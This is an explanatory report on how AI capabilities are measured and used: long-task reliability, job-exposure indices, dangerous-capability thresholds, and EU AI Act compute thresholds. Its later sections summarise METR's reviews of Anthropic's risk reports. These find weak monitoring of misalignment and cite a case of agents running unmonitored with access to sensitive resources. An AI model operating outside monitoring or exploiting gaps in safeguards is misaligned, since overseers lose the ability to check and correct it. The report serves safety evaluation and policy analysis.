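Sinha and colleagues used a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge to test whether a model's reliability stays constant from turn to turn. The model receives a list that pairs common words with numbers. In each turn, it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through turn 15 without an error. With a constant reliability of 99 percent per turn, that chance would have stayed above 50 percent for 68 turns.

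To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less often the model added correctly at turn 100, even though the researchers scored each addition relative to the previous total. Larger models performed better with a long history, but errors in it still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not lose accuracy this way, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

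A further test measured the longest list of numbers that each model could add correctly in a single turn at least 80 percent of the time.

| Model (2025) | Steps | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column applies the constant-reliability formula, so it is only a rough guide. It does show that a short test would reveal little, since all three models would probably get nearly full marks on 100 separate additions. The models can add the numbers in groups, which makes this test easier than a task where each step needs the previous result. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary for long real-world tasks, but not sufficient.

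### Whether the risk changes during a task

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew his earlier hypothesis that an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. Its parameter k is 1 if the risk is constant and below 1 if the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that agents do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones than his first model predicted.

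But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern, as Ord noted in 2025. Suppose an agent has a 90 percent chance of getting through each hour on half of the tasks and a 50 percent chance on the other half. It succeeds on 70 percent of one-hour tasks, 53 percent of two-hour tasks and 43 percent of three-hour tasks. The hourly risk of failure seems to fall from 30 percent in the first hour to 24 percent in the second and 19 percent in the third, although it is constant within every task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's are compatible with a constant or even rising risk.

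Zhao also tested whether the early steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. The open model Qwen3-8B had to do a chain of small calculations, each using the previous result. The short version had 24 steps, and the long version began with the same 24 steps and continued for 24 more. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

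Most of the difference seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop, about half of which came from the lists. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to about the level of the short version. These results come from two small models on one artificial task, so the size of the effect may not apply to frontier agents. They are still a good reason not to calculate success on long tasks from reliability on short ones.

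### Testing the parts or the whole

Tests of single capabilities are enough to rule a system out if the task requires a skill that the system clearly lacks and can't work around. They can also be enough to predict success on a short task if each step starts from conditions like those in its test and something reliable checks the result before the next step begins. For example, a company could use them to predict whether a model can process invoices if a person confirms the figures before the model enters them.

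Testing one part of a task separately can underestimate a model's ability if the test removes useful context. *Do Biological Structural Guarantees Earn Their Complexity?* (2026) describes a small trial in which a model had to locate a software bug, fix it and write a test for the fix. On one easy bug, the full sequence scored 0.97, while the three skills averaged 0.81 when tested separately. On a harder bug, the full sequence scored lower than the separate skills, at 0.35 compared with 0.52. Of the separate skills, the model scored lowest on writing a test, probably because it didn't know what the earlier steps had found. The trial covered only three bugs, with three attempts at each, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

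Testing the whole task also helps people choose between systems. *EVM-QuestBench* (2026) compared 20 models on 62 single-step and 45 multi-step programming tasks for blockchain transactions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was strong on single steps but weaker on the longer tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did the reverse. A buyer who looked only at the single-step scores could have picked one of three specialised coding models that scored close to zero on the longer tasks because they kept making errors such as leaving out a required import.

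Whole-task tests are hard to avoid for long tasks that need high reliability. To show with 95 percent confidence that a step fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Thirty faultless runs of a 100-step task provide those 3,000 steps and also test whether the model can continue from its own earlier work.

A pass or fail at the end doesn't show where a run went wrong, so Zhao recommends recording whether the run is still correct at fixed checkpoints. Evaluators can also supply correct intermediate results, as in the earlier bar-chart example, to find a weak step. If the invoice model reads the figures correctly and can add them when asked separately, but still enters the wrong total, the problem is in how it carries results from one step to the next.

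## Using capability estimates for jobs, risk thresholds and law

People use capability estimates to judge which jobs AI may change, whether a model is too dangerous to release, and which developers should have extra legal duties. A rough ranking is often enough for a study of jobs. A decision about release usually requires evidence that a model can't do something, which is harder to get. A law needs a threshold that developers can check in advance.

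### From work tasks to benchmarks

Work tasks rarely match AI benchmarks, but both can require the same abilities. For example, a program needs memory and planning to play chess well, and many workers need them for their jobs. In *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021) therefore connected jobs to benchmarks through 14 cognitive abilities, such as planning, navigation and communication. They described 119 occupations by 59 work tasks, then linked the tasks to the abilities and the abilities to 328 AI benchmarks.

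Six researchers judged which abilities each task inherently requires, first independently and then again after a discussion. An ability counted if at least two of them chose it. All six chose quantitative and logical reasoning for calculating prices, and no other ability got more than one vote. For resolving conflicts and negotiating, seven abilities counted, but only five would have if the threshold had been four votes. AI researchers linked the abilities to benchmarks in a similar way.

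An occupation's exposure to AI is then

exposure = Σ wⱼ · aⱼ, summed over the 14 abilities.

Here wⱼ is the share of the job's requirements that ability j makes up, and aⱼ is the share of AI research activity that concerns ability j. Suppose an online image screener needs only visual processing, while a surgeon needs visual processing and physical interaction equally. If 30 percent of research activity concerns visual processing and 5 percent concerns physical interaction (the numbers are invented), the screener's exposure is 0.30 and the surgeon's is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175.

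The surgeon's lower score makes sense, but the formula lets high values for some abilities offset low values for others. Even if research on physical interaction stopped and no machine could hold a scalpel, the surgeon would still score 0.15.

Tolan and colleagues measured activity around AI benchmarks rather than performance on them, by counting how often documents in an archive of AI news and research mentioned each benchmark. They chose this method because they saw no sound way to compare progress on benchmarks with different metrics, and they assumed that a lot of activity would soon lead to usable progress. Activity was a poor guide for language, where the share devoted to comprehension and expression declined slightly between 2008 and 2018, just before language models made large gains in that area.

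Using activity data from 2018, Tolan and colleagues estimated that doctors, teachers and office clerks were more exposed to AI than cleaners, waiters and shop assistants, and that exposure tended to rise with wages. They expected AI to help exposed workers more often than replace them.

### The OECD's levels

The OECD rates AI systems directly, on nine scales with five levels each. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers everything people can do with the ability in question. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them. The experts used test results where they could, but social interaction and creativity lack formal tests, so those ratings depend more on judgement.

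The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates the best systems of November 2024 at level 3 in language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory. It rates them at level 2 in social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation; and robotic intelligence.

No single system has this profile. The OECD's example of level 3 creativity is AlphaZero, Google's game-playing program, while it puts typical language models at level 2. An employer who needs creativity and language at level 3 can't assume that one product offers both. The levels also don't correspond across scales. On the knowledge scale, AI stops making up facts only at level 5, but on the metacognition scale it can critically evaluate what it knows at level 3. The OECD accepts that later versions may have to make the scales consistent.

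The ratings are two years old and predate the agents released in 2025. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026, along with a monthly survey of experts. In May 2026 it published *The OECD AI exposure measure*, which compares the capabilities an occupation requires with those AI has. A small gap means AI is close to what the job requires. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* (2026) reports averages from an analysis of about 900 occupations.

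| Occupational group | Capability gap |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Billing clerks, file clerks and data entry keyers have gaps of about zero. The article concludes that these workers face displacement now. The OECD says only that the index shows potential exposure over the next five to ten years, and that the outcome also depends on adoption, regulation and social choice.

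A rating that is wrong by one level would greatly change which jobs count as exposed. If AI's cognitive capabilities rose by one level, the exposed group would extend to computing, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. Such an error is quite possible, because the scales have only five levels and the experts hesitated over whether to place language models at level 2 or 3 in language.

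The two methods give different results for some professions. Teachers and doctors are among the more exposed occupations in Tolan and colleagues' study, but teaching, psychiatry and anaesthesiology rank among the least exposed on the OECD measure. The results differ because Tolan and colleagues asked whether a job uses abilities that AI researchers work on, while the OECD asked how far AI falls short of the level the job requires. A doctor's work can involve a lot of reading and reasoning and still require more than AI can do. Tolan and colleagues' measure is therefore more useful for predicting where AI tools will appear, and the OECD measure for judging which jobs AI could take over.

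### Asking workers about their work

Experts' opinions about AI become outdated quickly, but the demands of a job change slowly. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, therefore asked 410 employees in six fields how important each of 18 capabilities is for their work. They estimated the same capabilities for six AI systems from benchmark items, using ADeLe's method of rating demands. When a new model comes out, they can update the AI profiles without asking the employees again.

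Ideally, Prunty and colleagues would have rated work tasks on the same demand scales as the benchmark items. That would have required either a large set of real work examples or a lot of the employees' time, so they asked how important each capability was instead. Their suitability score is higher when a system is strong in the capabilities that matter most for a task, but it doesn't show whether the system is strong enough. In their analogy, knowing that an athlete can clear two metres predicts failure at three. An importance rating shows that a job requires high jumping, but not the height required. They therefore recommend using the scores to choose which tasks to pilot, not to replace the pilot.

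They also found that different workplace activities require much the same core capabilities, and that the AI systems' scores varied more between capabilities than between model families. If so, the scores may be of little use for distinguishing between products.

Other researchers skip capabilities and judge directly whether AI could do each task. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compares two ways of labelling tasks. Under the paper's alternative labels, 535 tasks with the benchmark label "directly exposed to AI" become unexposed, as do 3,149 with the benchmark label "exposed if AI has suitable tools". The relabelled tasks include firefighters radioing in a report on a fire and lawyers presenting cases to juries. Both involve language, which may explain their benchmark labels, but someone also has to be at the fire or in the courtroom.

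### Benchmark scores and usefulness at work

Benchmarks cover some parts of work much better than others. Tolan and colleagues found that metacognition, which includes knowing the limits of one's knowledge, was among the most relevant abilities across occupations, but there was almost no research activity on it or on social interaction. They suggest that the field lacked suitable benchmarks for agents in social settings.

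*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives reasons besides training for the tests why high scores may not translate into useful work. Benchmark makers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and they often compare new models with old ones rather than with people.

Epoch AI gave models tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to human work. The models had to gather context and use tools. In October 2026, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the grading criteria on average. The newer leading models that Hong tested in November still fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee.

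These results come from one research organisation, so they may not apply to a bank or a hospital. But Epoch's work consists largely of analysis, writing and programming, which should suit language models better than most jobs.

A model can also meet 65 percent of the criteria without finishing 65 percent of the tasks. A report with a good analysis and a wrong chart earns most of the marks, but nobody can publish it until someone finds and fixes the error.

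A model can be useful without meeting an employee's standard if checking its work is quick. Suppose a task takes a person H minutes, the model succeeds with probability p, and checking takes c minutes. If the person redoes every failed task from scratch, the average time is c + (1 − p)H, so using the model saves time if

c < p · H.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. If it succeeded equally often on an employer's one-hour tasks, using it would save working time as long as each check took less than about 44 minutes. A person can easily check a ten-field form in that time, but may not be able to check a literature review, because they might have to read everything again. The calculation also assumes that the check catches every error, and that an undetected error does no more harm than any other failure. An employer therefore needs to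 know what the errors look like and how much harm they do, and a capability score measures neither.

### From test results to a dangerous capability

Safety evaluators often need to turn a set of results into a yes-or-no answer. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI, describes one method in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025). Evaluators sort their tests by difficulty, run each several times and plot the success rate at each difficulty. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve falls to a chosen success rate, such as 10 percent. These are invented results for two models.

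| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 70% | 30% | 8% | 0% |
| Model B | 100% | 98% | 95% | 88% | 75% |

Model A's curve reaches 10 percent at a difficulty of about 3.9. With a threshold of 50 percent, its level would be 2.5. The lower threshold suits risk assessment better because an attacker can try many times. Model B's curve never falls to 10 percent, so the tests show only that its level is above 5.

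The next step is to build a threat model, which describes how someone could cause a particular harm and what capabilities that would take. There are usually several routes to the harm, and an AI model poses the risk if it meets all the requirements of at least one. In Irregular's example, an AI agent that can only write deceptive emails poses little danger of attacking a large company's network on its own. The danger is much greater if the agent also has basic skill at exploiting software flaws and moving from one computer to another.

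A claim that an AI system can do something is therefore easier to support than a claim that it cannot, because one success is enough. To support the claim that it cannot, evaluators have to find a missing capability in every route, including routes nobody has thought of. Better prompts or tools may also supply what was missing.

Even a long series of failures leaves some doubt. If a model fails a test 60 times out of 60, its true success rate could still be as high as 4.9 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a more than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Running more attempts reduces the doubt only for the tests the evaluators chose.

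### Tests that models have outgrown

The usual argument that a model cannot cause a particular harm relies on tests that are easier than causing it. If a model can't find flaws in a small program, it probably can't attack a well-defended network. The argument works only as long as models fail the tests, because a model that passes may or may not be able to do the harder task.

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 maxed out the tests that Anthropic had used to rule out the next level of autonomous research ability in earlier models. Anthropic then asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher who works remotely, and they said no. They knew the job and the model well, but they were judging their employer's product, and their survey answers are a different kind of evidence from a failed test.

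Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low. METR reviewed the argument with access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. That is a criticism of the evidence, and the risk may still have been very low.

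Harder tests would help, but comparing AI with people on them takes a lot of human work. Having two people each complete 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours in total. Another option is to compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without AI, but such a study can take months, and the developer may release another model before it ends.

A developer can also argue that a capable model is safe because safeguards would stop it from causing harm or because it wouldn't try to. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The company claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026.

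METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), describes another weakness in the safeguards, a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

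METR's agreement is therefore unlikely to last. It depends on the models being unable to do enough damage. That claim gets weaker with each new model, and tests are becoming less able to support it. If capabilities keep improving, Anthropic will have to rely more on safeguards and alignment, where METR found the case weaker.

### Capability terms in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bases some legal duties on a model's capabilities. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

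Neither definition includes a unit of measurement. Suppose one model has levels of 4, 4, 4 and 1 on four abilities, and another has level 3 on all of them. The first has the higher average, but only the second reaches level 3 on every ability, so it isn't clear which is more general. Neither model matches or exceeds the other on every ability, either. And because high-impact capabilities are defined by comparison with the most advanced models, a model can lose them without changing when better models appear.

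In practice, training compute is used as a proxy for both generality and high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. For generality, the Commission's 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of 10²³ operations for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. A model above that threshold still does not count as general-purpose if it can do only a narrow task.

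Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the higher threshold. A model a quarter of its size, trained on the same text, would use about 9 × 10²⁴ and fall just below. Yet Zhou and colleagues found the largest Llama model only slightly better than the second largest on nearly all their scales, so the threshold can evidently fall between two models with similar capabilities. It also doesn't account for better training methods, which make newer models more capable for the same compute.

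Compute has an advantage over capability scores because a developer can estimate it before training begins and it doesn't change afterwards. If the law set a threshold at an ECI of 155, nobody could say with confidence whether Gemini 3 Pro was above it, because 155 lies well inside the model's 90 percent interval. Refitting the index after a rival's release could also change a model's legal status.

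Under the Act, a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk. The Act lists criteria for designation but doesn't specify how to weigh them. They include benchmark results, the number of tasks the model can do without further training, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy, its tools, its size and its number of users.

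The Commission's Joint Research Centre, where most of Tolan's co-authors worked, has proposed a list of 14 abilities that could support a more direct measure. A regulator could estimate a model's level on each ability and define generality by how many abilities reach a given level. The regulator would need test results for each model, because the 2021 study counted only research activity. Someone would also have to defend the list and the required level in court.

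### How much error each use can bear

How certain an estimate has to be depends on the consequences of a mistake. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if a model has some dangerous capability. The precaution is worthwhile if the probability that the model has the capability is above C/L. If the loss is a thousand times the cost, the threshold is 0.1 percent, and an evaluator who is 95 percent sure that the capability is absent should still recommend the precaution. Similarly, a company should try a pilot that could earn five times its cost if the chance of success is above 20 percent.

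| Use | Most serious error | Chance to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tasks for a pilot | Wasting the cost of the pilot | Good, since the pilot itself shows the error |
| Planning training or education | Preparing people for the wrong jobs | Slow, because courses and careers take years |
| Ruling out a dangerous capability | Releasing a model that can cause great harm | Poor, especially once others can download the model |
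| Deciding which legal duties apply | Missing a risky model or burdening a harmless one | Fair, through designation and appeal |

Studies of jobs can tolerate a lot of random error, but not an error that affects many occupations at once. If the OECD rates AI's reasoning one level too low, it underestimates exposure in every occupation that requires reasoning above the rated level.

Legal thresholds can be fairly crude if they are stable and open to challenge. Most speed limits, for example, apply equally to good and bad drivers. But a crude threshold is less suitable for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release, and a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations may still need testing for dangerous capabilities.
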